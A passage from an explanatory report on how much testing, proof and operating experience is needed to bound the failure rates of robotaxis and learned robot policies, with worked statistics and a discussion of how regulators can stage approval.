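An independent comparison found a smaller effect in the same direction. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports results from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06.

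Nobody can make this comparison for the other robotaxi companies because only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles. American rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The RAND calculation leaves out what engineers knew about the car before it drove, but Bayesian methods can include it. The assessor states a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before testing, and then updates it with the test results. The result is a probability that the failure rate is below some limit, which a classical bound doesn't provide.

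Few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution, and when a test produces few or no failures, the details they invent can determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior. Zhao and colleagues use two beliefs: that the death rate per mile meets an engineering goal ε with probability θ, and that it cannot be lower than some tiny floor. Infinitely many distributions fit those beliefs, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the safety claim.

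For a record without deaths, that worst distribution has only two points. It puts the whole probability θ at ε, because among cars that meet the goal, these are the least likely to have a clean record. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above the claimed limit p, because among cars that miss the limit, these are the most likely to have a clean record. After n clean miles, the confidence in the claim is

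θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

If c is the confidence the assessor wants, the number of miles is approximately

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε).

In the example by Zhao and colleagues, the claim is that the car is as safe as human drivers, so p is 1.09 × 10^-8. The goal, ε, is a hundred times stricter, and the assessor is 90% sure that the car meets it. For 95% confidence, the fraction inside the logarithm is (0.95 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.9), or 2.11. Its logarithm is 0.747, and dividing by p − ε gives 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure.

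The next table changes only the prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues give the results for 10% and 90%, and the others come from the same formula.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts with a prior belief of 50% needs almost exactly as many miles as the classical method requires. One who starts at 95% needs no driving, which is logically correct but shows how heavily the required mileage depends on the prior belief.

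Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. The assessor would ask what fraction of similar systems, verified equally well, later proved free of dangerous faults. A robot policy without such a subsystem has no comparable track record, so 90% would be hard to justify.

The same arithmetic applies to robots with less demanding targets. Suppose a team wants to show that its robot arm causes a safety failure in fewer than 0.1% of trials, and has good grounds for being 90% sure that the rate is at most 0.01%. The team needs about 830 trials without a failure, instead of the 2,995 it would need without that prior evidence.

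### Where prior evidence does not help

With these beliefs, no amount of driving without a death supports a claim stricter than the engineering goal, ε, because the assessor has no reason to think the rate is below ε rather than equal to it. Claims slightly weaker than the goal also require a great deal of driving. To show a death rate below 1.2 × 10^-10, the assessor with 90% prior confidence would need about 68 billion miles, compared with 25 billion by the classical method.

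If one person dies during the test, the requirement in the example with 90% prior confidence rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the classical requirement rises only to 435 million. The increase is larger because the worst distribution now puts the probability θ at the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10^-15 deaths per mile. A car that safe would almost never be in a fatal crash, so the death counts heavily against the belief that the car meets its goal. Raising the floor to 10^-12 would lower the requirement to about 920 million miles, so the result depends strongly on a value that road testing cannot check.

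The conservative method still needs far more miles than a standard Bayesian analysis when the record includes many deaths. For a death rate 20% below the human one, with 43 deaths in the record, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the conservative method needs 79 billion miles. A standard Bayesian analysis that starts with all rates equally likely needs 6.4 billion. Prior evidence can shorten a test that has no failures, but a developer who expects some failures shouldn't count on a shorter test.

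### Confidence bootstrapping

Many developers start with a few machines and add more if nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) examines how much future operation a record without mishaps can justify. It calculates the probability that the fleet will get through a further period without a mishap, rather than a bound on the failure rate. A mishap is whatever harmful event the assessor has chosen to count.

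The simplest version needs one prior belief, the probability P that the system has no dangerous design fault and so will never cause a mishap. Suppose it has operated for some time without one, and the question is whether it will get through k times as much operation again. Let y be the probability that a faulty system would have had a clean record so far. The probability of no mishap in the next period is then

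[P + (1 − P)y^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)y].

The value of y is unknown, so the method uses the one that gives the fleet the lowest chance of avoiding a mishap in the next period. If P is 90% and k is 5, that value is about 0.69, and the chance is 94%. This worst case is a fault rare enough to have probably stayed hidden so far, but common enough to cause a mishap in the next period.

Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the amount of future operation that meets the required confidence. The table gives the prior belief needed for 95% confidence. The last column converts the horizon into calendar time for a fleet that grows at a constant rate.

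| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior probability of no fault | Future time, as a multiple of past time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 92% | 1.45 |
| 10 | 93% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 95% | 9.05 |

The horizon is shorter for a growing fleet than for one of constant size. If a company adds machines at a constant rate, its total operating time grows with the square of the calendar time t, so the horizon is (√(k + 1) − 1)t instead of kt. With k at 5, a year without a mishap justifies about another year and a half of operation. The production rate doesn't affect the horizon as long as it stays constant, but a sudden increase shortens it. For example, with the same k, the horizon after five years of steady growth is 7.2 years. Doubling production at that point reduces it to 5.8 years, and quadrupling production reduces it to 4.5.

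Bishop and colleagues also describe a fleet for a restricted site such as a mine or factory, a setting closer to that of most robots. After five vehicles run for two years without a mishap, the company adds ten a month, and the horizon drops to ten months. If the company adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. A developer can therefore choose a growth rate that always leaves enough time to react, and a regulator could use the same calculation in a staged permit.

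However, past operation cannot replace prior belief. The bottom row of the table shows that someone who wants 95% confidence over a future period a hundred times as long as the past operation must have been almost 95% sure to begin with that the system had no dangerous faults. Assigning a probability to being completely fault-free makes little sense for a learned policy with billions of weights.

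Bishop and colleagues offer only a short-term approximation for such systems. It applies when an assessor has some confidence that the accident rate is very low, because a system with such a rate behaves almost like a faultless one while the expected number of accidents stays near zero. In their example, the assessor is 80% sure that the accident rate is at most 10^-8 per kilometre, and the approximation holds for about a million kilometres of test driving. For a robot with a limit of 10^-6 accidents per hour, the equivalent is 10,000 hours, or five robots working single shifts for a year. That could cover a small pilot, though the assessor would still need a reason to be 80% sure that the robot meets the limit.

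### When a clean record counts for less

All these calculations assume that miles or hours are independent, but cars running identical software on the same streets may all succeed or all fail for the same reason.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for an assessor who doubts that test outcomes are independent. Its model has two unknowns, the overall probability of failure and the probability of failure immediately after another failure. If the second is higher than the first, failures cluster, and long stretches without failure are normal even for an unreliable system.

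If the assessor gives any probability to such clustering, a growing record without failures eventually lowers confidence that the system meets its limit. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses, without clustering, would probably have failed at least once in a million uses, while a system with perfectly clustered failures might never have failed during the test, however long it ran. Perfect clustering therefore becomes a better explanation of the clean record as the record grows. In practice, perfect clustering could mean that every test was too easy or that the equipment for detecting failures was broken.

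If the system might have no faults, confidence levels off rather than falling. For an assessor who assigns a 70% probability to the system being faultless and 5% to its failures being clustered, confidence levels off at about 93%, and further testing without failures would not raise it to 95%. A few isolated failures can help in the long run, because they show that the system can fail and then recover and that the detector works, but the assessor still needs many more successful trials after them.

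*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) concludes that, after a very long clean record, assuming independence can give the most optimistic answer that the assessor's own beliefs allow. It is better to look for evidence against the pessimistic explanations for the clean record. For example, a robotics team could stage a few harmless contacts to check that the log records them, and run the robot at the times and places that are hardest for it.

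### Incomplete records

An operating record can also leave out what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor that checks a self-driving car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger. In the paper's hypothetical example, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two failures of each kind. A less detailed log would show four failures without separating the two kinds.

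Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor with the less detailed log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when using the data cautiously, for instance by assuming the worst about each failure. A pessimistic assumption about past failures may still lead to an optimistic prediction, because the mix of failures affects which underlying failure rates are plausible. Their method therefore includes uncertainty about the missing details in the calculation.

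Even a detailed log may not be enough to tell whether an intervention was necessary. If the monitor makes the car brake and there is no collision, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Someone has to work out what would have happened without braking, usually by simulation, which again raises the question of whether the simulator is accurate. The same applies to a robot arm that stops when a person approaches.

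Missing details matter most when there are few events. Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks a case as unknown if the report hasn't arrived before publication. Three more serious crashes would raise its count from three to six. That would still be far below the 50 expected from human drivers, but it could change the result of a comparison between two robotaxi companies.

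### Software updates

Waymo's record combines miles driven by many versions of its software and hardware. The company argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for useful statistics, and that researchers routinely pool versions when they study other car safety systems. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect of the whole service so far, but it doesn't show that the version now on the road is as safe as the average of its predecessors. Waymo relies on a separate approval process before each release to establish that.

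The time a new version would need to build its own safety record depends on the type of harm. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, or 17 million a month. To show that a single version has fewer serious crashes than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive about 13 million miles without one, which would take a little over three weeks. To show that the version's death rate is below the national rate, it would need 275 million miles without a death, or about 16 months of driving. A company that updates its software every few months could therefore check each version for serious crashes, but would replace it before it had driven enough miles to check for deaths.

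Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of an old version's driving record can count as evidence for the safety of a new version. The old version might, for example, have driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough to support the claim in their first example. How much of that record counts depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is at least as safe.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
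|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

In the last row, the new version needs more miles than the old one did because the calculation for the old version started with 90% confidence that it met a very strict goal, while the calculation for the new one starts only with the weaker belief that it is probably no worse. An even longer clean record for the old version can eventually increase the miles the new one needs, because it suggests that the old version was almost perfect, which makes it easier to believe that the new one is worse.

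The retrained π0.5 described earlier kept its standard test score but did much worse when objects were moved, so 99% seems too generous for robot policies unless the update is very small. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out that a fatal accident could also make the data a company has collected obsolete, because the company may have to redesign the car afterwards.

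### What a robot fleet's record could bound

Humanoids and warehouse robots could build up evidence the same way cars do. The table assumes that each robot works 2,000 hours a year, all of them run the same policy, and their hours are independent.

| Robots working for a year | Hours | Bound with no injuries (95% confidence) | Bound with one injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | One in 6,700 hours | One in 4,200 hours |
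| 100 | 200,000 | One in 67,000 hours | One in 42,000 hours |
| 1,000 | 2 million | One in 670,000 hours | One in 420,000 hours |
| 10,000 | 20 million | One in 6.7 million hours | One in 4.2 million hours |

A year without an injury is compatible with a true rate of three injuries a year, whatever the size of the fleet. If the company then makes the fleet ten times larger, the same rate per robot means thirty injuries a year. A pilot with ten humanoids and no injuries is therefore weak evidence about the safety of a rollout of thousands.

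Outsiders can calculate such a bound only if the company publishes the hours as well as the injuries. The number of robots delivered or boxes moved cannot replace the hours, because robots may stand idle and a box may take ten seconds or a minute to move. A useful record would also report the hours with people within reach separately, define what counts as an injury, and list the software version for each period. It would include how often someone was supervising the robot remotely or standing by to stop it.

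Interventions by those supervisors are more frequent than injuries, so a company can measure their rate much sooner. A fleet with one intervention every 100 hours would record about 100 in 10,000 hours, enough to estimate the rate to within 20%. But a falling rate does not necessarily mean that the robot is getting safer. Zhao, Robu and colleagues warn that test drivers in self-driving cars may trust the car more as it improves and become slower to notice when they need to take over. A supervisor who has watched a robot work without trouble for months may also miss the moment to stop it, and missed interventions lower the recorded rate.

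## Proofs and separate safety functions

It can take years of operation to put an upper bound on the rate of a rare harm. Testing can be much shorter if a small component prevents the harm and engineers can analyse that component separately from the learned policy. Light curtains around factory cells work this way, and researchers are trying to develop similar protection for robots that share a room with people.

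### Proving most cases and sampling the rest

Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, calculate how much testing a partial proof can save for ordinary software. Suppose a proof rules out failure in all but a fraction w of real use, and the program fails in a share r of the remaining cases. The overall failure rate is w × r. To show that it is at most τ, a tester only has to show that r is at most τ/w. By the rule of three, the number of clean runs needed is

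n = 3w/τ,

all drawn from the remaining cases. Without the proof it would be 3/τ, so the proof cuts the sample by a factor of 1/w. For a limit of one failure in a billion runs, the requirement falls from 3 billion runs to 3 million if w is 0.001, and to 3,000 if w is one in a million. If w is no larger than the limit itself, the tester needs no runs at all.

In one example, a monitoring program can fail only when its input is 50 or more. A solver (software that checks logical formulas) proves in one step that the program is safe for smaller inputs, which make up 99.43% of use. Sampling only the remaining inputs makes each test run 176 times as informative.

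The same arithmetic applies to a robot if someone can supply the proof. In the earlier cup example, a glass stood beside the cup in 2% of jobs. Suppose the limit is one collision in 1,000 trials, and a conventional monitor keeps the arm inside a space that engineers can prove is clear whenever there is no glass. The tester then has to show a collision rate below 5% in jobs with a glass, which takes 59 clean trials instead of 2,995, or 4 hours of robot time instead of 202. Importance sampling could not save this much, because it still needs many ordinary trials. The saving depends on how often a glass is present. If it is present in 6% of jobs, the same 59 trials support a limit of only 3 in 1,000.

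The method does not transfer directly to a policy with billions of weights. Ray and Thakkar's tool divides the inputs along the program's own branches, such as "is x below 50?", and a large network has no manageable set of such branches. The tool also handles only whole-number arithmetic and requires the frequency of each input. A VLA's input includes camera images, and nobody can write down exactly which images contain a hand or how often each one will appear. Even a complete proof about the policy's output would not show whether the arm hits the glass, because that also depends on how the arm and the objects move.

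### FEARL's small safety module

Verifying a network means checking that no input in a given range makes it choose a forbidden action. This problem is NP-complete, so verification time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Corsi and colleagues therefore designed FEARL, the navigation system described earlier, so that only a small part of it has to be verified.

FEARL's controller is a large model that condenses the instruction and, in most versions, a camera image into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The safety module, a network with two layers of 32 units, uses that list and readings from a dedicated sensor to choose the action. On the indoor robot, the sensor measures 11 laser distances across the half-circle ahead, and the actions are turning left, turning right and driving forward.

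The safety rules refer only to the sensor. One forbids driving forward when the three central distances are all below 20 centimetres. The verification covers every list of numbers the controller could produce, so its result doesn't depend on whether the controller interprets the instruction or detects the room's layout correctly.

To find out where the module obeys the rules, the team extended ε-ProVe, a method that Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, had developed. It works as follows:

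1. The software takes a box of possible inputs and tries 3,500 random points in it.
2. If the module chooses an allowed action at every point, the software certifies the box.
3. If the module chooses a forbidden action at every point, the software marks the box as unsafe.
4. If the results are mixed, the software cuts the box in two and repeats the test on each part, down to a set depth.

While running, the robot carries out the module's action directly if the current input lies in a certified box. Otherwise, the shield checks the action and replaces it if it breaks a rule.

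In simulation, the certified boxes covered 78.9–99.4% of the possible inputs by volume, and the analysis took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes. The shielded robots had no safety violations. The shield replaced at most 1.13% of actions on average, but the success rate of the version with a VLA controller fell from 80.1% to 68.2%, so even rare interventions can evidently prevent a robot from finishing its task.

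### What the certificate guarantees

A certified box can still contain unsafe inputs, because the certificate comes from sampling. The formula is the same as for a hardware test without failures: if all n random points in a box are safe, then at least a share R of the box is safe, with confidence 1 − R^n. For a share of 99.5% and 3,500 points, the chance of wrongly certifying a box is at most 0.995^3,500, or about 2 in 100 million. The team aims for 99.99% confidence in all the boxes together, which is achievable for up to about 4,000 boxes.

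The guarantee is therefore that, with 99.99% confidence, the module chooses a forbidden action in at most 0.5% of the certified volume. This is a statement about volume, whereas a safety claim concerns how often the robot breaks a rule. Corsi and colleagues connect the two with a bound:

share of steps with a forbidden action ≤ 0.5% × certified share of the volume × d.

The factor d measures how strongly the robot's time concentrates on particular inputs. It equals 1 if the robot spends its time evenly over all possible inputs, and is higher otherwise. For the indoor robot with 78.9% certified, the bound is at best 0.39% of steps. An episode can last 500 steps, so even that bound allows about two forbidden actions per episode. In a real room, most combinations of 11 distances never occur, so d is probably far above 1 and the bound may be useless.

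The physical robot had a weaker certificate. To save computing time, the team tried only 100 points per box. It states 97.6% confidence that at most 0.5% of a box is unsafe, but the formula gives only 39% confidence for a single box. At 97.6% confidence, 100 safe points show only that at most 3.7% of a box is unsafe. The 18 shielded hardware trials are too few to make up for the weaker certificate.

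An exhaustive check would solve both problems, and it is feasible for some networks of this kind. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) followed the sampling step with a verifier that covers every input in a box. This took about two hours per policy on a simple simulated navigation task. A certified box contains no unsafe inputs, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which inputs in the box the robot encounters most often. Trials without failures are not a substitute for this check, because five policies in the same paper had no collisions in 100 trials, yet the verifier found unsafe inputs for all five.

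Even an exhaustive proof covers only the rules as engineers wrote them. At 20 centimetres, FEARL's three central laser rays span about 12 centimetres. A chair leg might block only one of them, and then the rule against driving forward would not apply.

### A bound on dangerous failures per hour

In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) estimate a PFHd, the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, which machinery standards use for safety functions. Their system uses camera images to predict where a person's joints will be over the next 0.4 seconds and draws a sphere around each predicted position. A separate safety program lets the arm continue only if it can stop before reaching any space the person might occupy.

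In this design, the arm can cause a dangerous contact only if a prediction fails, meaning that a joint ends up outside its sphere. Most failed predictions do no harm because the person is nowhere near the arm. The team therefore bounds the two probabilities separately:

PFHd ≤ N × P(F) × P(D | F).

N is the number of safety checks per hour, P(F) is an upper bound on the probability that a prediction fails, and P(D | F) is an upper bound on the probability that a failed prediction leads to dangerous contact.

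The program checks the arm's motion every 4 milliseconds, so N is 900,000. To estimate P(F), the team ran the predictor on recordings of human movement from a public dataset and found 436 failures. Successive predictions use almost the same stretch of movement, so the team calculated the bound from a smaller effective sample size. The paper gives 1.3% for P(F).

For P(D | F), the team replayed the 436 failures in simulation, with the person at random positions and angles around an arm doing a pick-and-place job. Four of 265 billion placements led to dangerous contact, which gives a Clopper-Pearson bound of about 8.1 × 10^-11. Multiplying the three numbers gives

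900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10^-11 = 9.5 × 10^-7 dangerous failures per hour,

with 99.999% confidence. This is just under the upper limit for performance level d. Testing alone would take more than 3 million failure-free hours, even at 95% confidence.

The team also tested two more cautious ways of drawing the regions.

| Method | Median size of region | Dangerous contacts | Bound per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
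| Learned prediction, separate margin for each joint and time | 0.090 m³ | 4 | 9.5 × 10^-7 |
| Learned prediction, largest margin used throughout | 0.413 m³ | 0 | 1.9 × 10^-8 |
| Current position plus movement at up to 2 metres a second | 0.686 m³ | 0 | 1.6 × 10^-7 |

Larger regions lower the bound, but they would also make the arm stop more often.

### How far the hourly bound can be trusted

The 265 billion placements contain only 436 different failures, each replayed about 600 million times. The replays measure precisely how often those failures would lead to contact, but provide no evidence about other failures. Suppose one failed prediction in 100 came from a movement missing from the recordings, such as a stumble towards the arm, and led to dangerous contact in one placement in a million. Those failures would add about 1.2 × 10^-4 dangerous failures per hour, more than 100 times the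 limit for level d.

All the test recordings come from one person, so the sample size for a claim about other workers is one. The results suggest that people differ. The team used another person's movements to set the spheres so that a joint would fall outside one time in 10,000, but in the test a joint fell outside 1.6 times in 10,000.

The simulation also assumes that the person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each hour. If a worker were there for 30 minutes and the risk grew in proportion, the bound would rise to 1.2 × 10^-5, which is only level a. The team removed all movements faster than 2 metres a second because the standard for positioning safeguards assumes that people don't move faster than that, although a worker who jerks a hand back in surprise might.

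Thumm and colleagues say the bound is valid for their simulated conditions and plan to test more varied movements. They also note that a low PFHd is not enough for certification. Their system has no backup hardware, so it cannot by itself meet the standard's requirements for tolerating faults. A prediction took a median of 66 milliseconds, while the camera delivers a new image every 40 milliseconds. The team has yet to guarantee that predictions arrive in time. The recordings come from two ordinary cameras, but the physical robot used a single depth camera.

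Despite these weaknesses, the approach makes the missing evidence easier to collect. A company could record hundreds of workers doing their normal jobs, with no robot present and no risk to anyone, and recalculate the bound.

### When two protections can be multiplied

Suppose a policy fails to avoid a person once in 100 encounters, and a separate protective stop also fails once in 100. Both will usually fail together more often than once in 10,000, which would be the rate if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain why in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Some situations are harder than others, so a failure of one protection makes a failure of the other more likely. For example, someone crouching in a dark coat might go undetected by both the policy's camera and the camera that triggers the stop.

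They show that multiplication is valid for a different pair of numbers. If the second protection is so simple that it may have no dangerous design fault at all, the system's failure probability is at most

(probability that the policy fails) × (probability that the simple protection has a fault).

The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant where a hard-wired system backs up about 100,000 lines of shutdown software. For a robot, 299 encounters without a failure would bound the policy's failure rate at 1%. If engineers could also justify 99% confidence that the safety stop is free of faults, the combined bound would be one in 10,000. Showing that by testing alone would take about 30,000 encounters. Random hardware failures need a separate allowance.

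The two numbers are difficult to justify together. According to Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, an assessor's doubts about the two parts may still be related. For example, the same misunderstanding of how people approach the robot could affect both the policy's tests and the design of the stop.

### Sensor faults

A proof about a safety module assumes that the module's sensor readings are right. When FEARL's laser scanner returns no valid reading in some direction, the software records the maximum distance, 3 metres, so a surface that doesn't reflect the laser looks like open space. The software also averages up to five scans, taken about a tenth of a second apart. If someone steps in front of the robot, the average may take half a second to fall below 20 centimetres. The simulated robot would travel 12.5 centimetres in that time at its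 top speed.

The safety module and the shield use the same laser, so one fault can defeat both. For example, Littlewood and Rushby trace a 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330 to a poor method of filtering sensor data that had no independent backup.

Designers can add a second sensor of a different kind and treat a missing reading as an obstacle, though the robot will then make more unnecessary stops. They would still have to measure how often the sensors miss something. Bounding that rate at 1% takes 299 trials without a miss, using objects and people as varied as those the robot will encounter. This test is much easier than running the whole policy because nothing has to move towards anyone.

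Without such guarantees, a shield may still leave many failures. *CarryOn* (2026) compares its own shield with an adapted version of AEGIS, the collision filter described earlier, in simulated tasks. The share of episodes with a violation fell from 42.0% to 17.2% for one VLA and from 44.8% to 26.1% for another.

### Harms that a distance sensor cannot detect

A robot can keep a safe distance from everything and still hand someone the wrong medicine. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that FEARL's rules do not cover harms of this kind, such as leaving a glass too near the edge of a table.

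*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard for such cases. The guard infers safety conditions from the robot's recent actions and surroundings, writes them as program code and checks them as the robot works. An inspector can read the code, but the quality of the conditions depends on how accurately the learned model interprets the scene. Testers therefore also have to estimate the model's error rate from trials.

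Designers can sometimes reduce a safety requirement to something a simple device can check. A pharmacy robot could scan the barcode on each package and compare it with the prescription. Suppose the scan rules out a wrong medicine in all but the 1% of handovers where the label is damaged and the policy has to recognise the package by sight. To show that fewer than one handover in 10,000 goes wrong, testers would need about 300 correct handovers of packages with damaged labels, instead of 30,000 ordinary ones. The robot could also refuse to hand over any package it can't scan, but the delay might harm a patient who needs the medicine urgently.

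### Stops that are dangerous

A shield also needs a safe action to fall back on. FEARL's indoor robot has no stop action, and if obstacles are close enough on both sides, the written rules forbid all three of its actions. Adding a stop action would fix this for a wheeled robot but not for a humanoid, which, as Novanta points out, needs continuous control to stay upright.

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes an alternative called runtime assurance, in which a verified backup controller takes over when the main one is about to break a safety limit. A humanoid's backup might lower the robot into a crouch. The backup would have to work from any posture the robot might be in, including mid-stride with a heavy box. It would also need power, working motors and a working balance sensor, whereas a factory arm can usually stop safely without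 power.

Testers would have to trigger the backup at random moments during normal work. If 299 takeovers pass without a fall, the upper bound on the chance of a fall is 1% per takeover. For a robot that needs the backup once every 100 hours, that bound allows up to one fall per 10,000 hours. Lowering the bound to one fall per million hours would require about 30,000 takeovers without a fall, or a policy that needs the backup far less often.

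## How regulators should treat preliminary evidence

Few developers will have run 30,000 takeovers, or even 299, when they first ask to use a robot among people. The regulator then has to decide from a small study, and making the developer wait for a larger one also has drawbacks.

### One failure outweighs many clean trials

A small study can show that a robot exceeds a strict limit on its failure rate, but it cannot show that the robot meets one. One serious failure in 20 trials rules out true failure rates below 0.26% at 95% confidence, because a robot with a lower rate would fail at least once in fewer than 5% of 20-trial tests. Twenty trials without a serious failure rule out only rates above 14% at the same confidence.

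A failure within the first n trials rules out failure rates below about 0.051/n, while n trials without a failure rule out rates above about 3/n. The table applies these bounds to three limits.

| Limit | One failure shows the robot exceeds it, if it happens within | Clean record needed to show the robot meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% per trial | 5 trials | 299 trials |
| 0.1% per trial | 51 trials | 2,995 trials |
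| One in a million hours | 51,000 hours | 3 million hours |

A regulator can justify a restriction much sooner than an approval, though not always after a single failure. If the limit is a 1% failure rate, a robot that just meets it has an 18% chance of failing at least once in 20 trials. Two failures in 20 trials would justify a restriction, because they rule out failure rates below 1.8%. A regulator that monitors many robots will also see good ones fail. If 100 robots each have a failure rate of 0.1% and run 20 trials, about two of them will fail at least once.

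When regulators restrict a robot after one failure, they should normally pause its use while the developer looks for the cause. A repair and a new inspection routine may be enough if the robot hit someone because a cable came loose. But if the cause was that it doesn't recognise people in dark coats, the failure will recur whenever such a person comes near.

### Four positions on what is enough

Under the strictest position, developers should demonstrate a numerical level of safety before the public has to share space with the machine. SFCTA's *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025), a letter on California's draft rules for self-driving vehicles, argues for something close to this. The draft let the state's Department of Motor Vehicles refuse a permit if a vehicle posed an "unreasonable risk" but never defined the term. The SFCTA wanted limits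 on the rates of collisions, injuries and deaths, possibly based on an attentive, sober human driver in comparable conditions. It also wanted at least a million miles of driving under each permit instead of 50,000. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 25 miles a day, could cover 50,000 miles in 20 days.

A million miles is a reasonable figure for comparing overall crash rates with those of human drivers. If no crash occurs in that distance, the upper bound is 3 crashes per million miles, just below the 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles that American police recorded in 2022. After only 50,000 miles without a crash, the rate could still be 18 times the human one. But a million miles is far too little to compare rates of serious injury, and the figure means little unless the authority also limits the number of crashes. The SFCTA itself notes that a Cruise robotaxi hit and dragged a pedestrian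 after millions of miles of testing.

When this approach errs, it keeps a safer machine out of use. If regulators had held Waymo's cars back until Waymo had proved a lower death rate, and people had driven the 220.6 million miles instead, there would have been about 47 more crashes with a serious injury or death. But nobody could have known that from the crash statistics when Waymo started.

A second position is that regulators should permit use in stages and limit how many people each stage exposes to the robots. Bishop and colleagues' confidence bootstrapping is a mathematical version of this approach. The best argument for stages is that some evidence comes only from use, such as how often a child grabs the robot's arm. A small first stage also limits the harm if the robots turn out to be dangerous. If each robot injures someone every 1,000 hours, ten robots working 2,000 hours each will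 cause about 20 injuries in a year, while a thousand would cause 2,000. But the people around those ten robots could still be hurt, and they may never have agreed to take part.

Others would rely on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such arguments for Britain's defence research laboratory, covering autonomous systems with machine-learned parts. The developer breaks a broad claim, such as "the arm is safe beside people", into narrower ones that evidence can support or refute, and must explain at each step why the evidence bears on the claim.

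Developers using the templates must also list "defeaters", or reasons to doubt the argument. Suppose the evidence is 299 clean trials with a mannequin beside the arm. If the logs include a strike on the mannequin's hand, the claim is in doubt. If the mannequin never moved, the trials don't support the claim well, though it may still be true. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case to try to refute the claim, which seems particularly useful when the developer has chosen all the tests.

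Where no detailed standard exists, a safety case can combine trials, simulation, proofs and operating records. However, there is no agreed way to turn the remaining doubts into a probability. If reviewers miss a false assumption, every robot sold on the basis of that safety case may have the same fault. The SFCTA warned that safety cases often run to hundreds of pages and doubted that the DMV had the staff to review them.

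The fourth position, familiar from machinery standards, is to rely on separate safety functions and leave the policy largely unexamined. The authority then doesn't have to judge a network with billions of weights. This approach fails when the robot causes harm that a stop can't prevent, such as handing over the wrong medicine. If the stop is overcautious, people may also switch it off or go back to a more dangerous way of doing the job.

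A regulator can combine these positions and should weigh them according to the type of harm. If simply stopping the robot removes the danger, a separate safety function needs far less testing than the learned policy would. If stopping doesn't remove the danger, staged deployment seems best, with a safety case that includes a numerical bound for each stage. Requiring full demonstration before deployment makes most sense when a single failure could kill someone and nobody could intervene in time.

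### A staged scheme in numbers

Suppose a developer wants to use a robot arm that hands cups to people. In the first stage, the arm completes 299 trials with a moving mannequin and no safety failure. This takes about 20 hours and gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. The authority then permits 100 supervised trials with volunteers. At a failure rate of 1%, those trials would produce one failure on average.

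The expected number of failures is an average, so the actual number may be higher. The next table shows how often 100 trials would produce at least one or at least two failures.

| True failure rate | At least one failure | At least two failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 63% | 26% |
| 5% | 99% | 96% |

Ending the stage at the first failure catches most robots with a 1% failure rate but also stops one in ten of those with a 0.1% rate. Waiting for a second failure nearly eliminates those false alarms but misses about three quarters of the robots with a 1% rate. The stricter rule is appropriate when a failure could injure someone, and the looser one when it would only spill water.

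If all 100 supervised trials are clean, the record grows to 399 trials and the bound falls to 0.75%. The next stage can have 133 trials, because the expected number of failures at the new bound is again one. Each clean stage increases the total by a third. After eight such stages, the robot has completed about 2,990 clean trials and the bound is 0.1%.

The authority may recalculate this bound after every trial, provided that the programme ends at the first failure. A robot with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, and later checks don't increase its chance of being wrongly certified as meeting the 1% limit. If the authority allows failures, repeated checks raise that chance, so it needs a sequential test.

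The calculation also assumes that the trials with volunteers resemble those with the mannequin, but people reach for the cup early, change their minds or turn to talk to someone. On their own, 100 failure-free trials with volunteers give a bound of 3%. The authority should look at both figures, and use the 3% if the arm behaves differently around real people.

### How much exposure to permit

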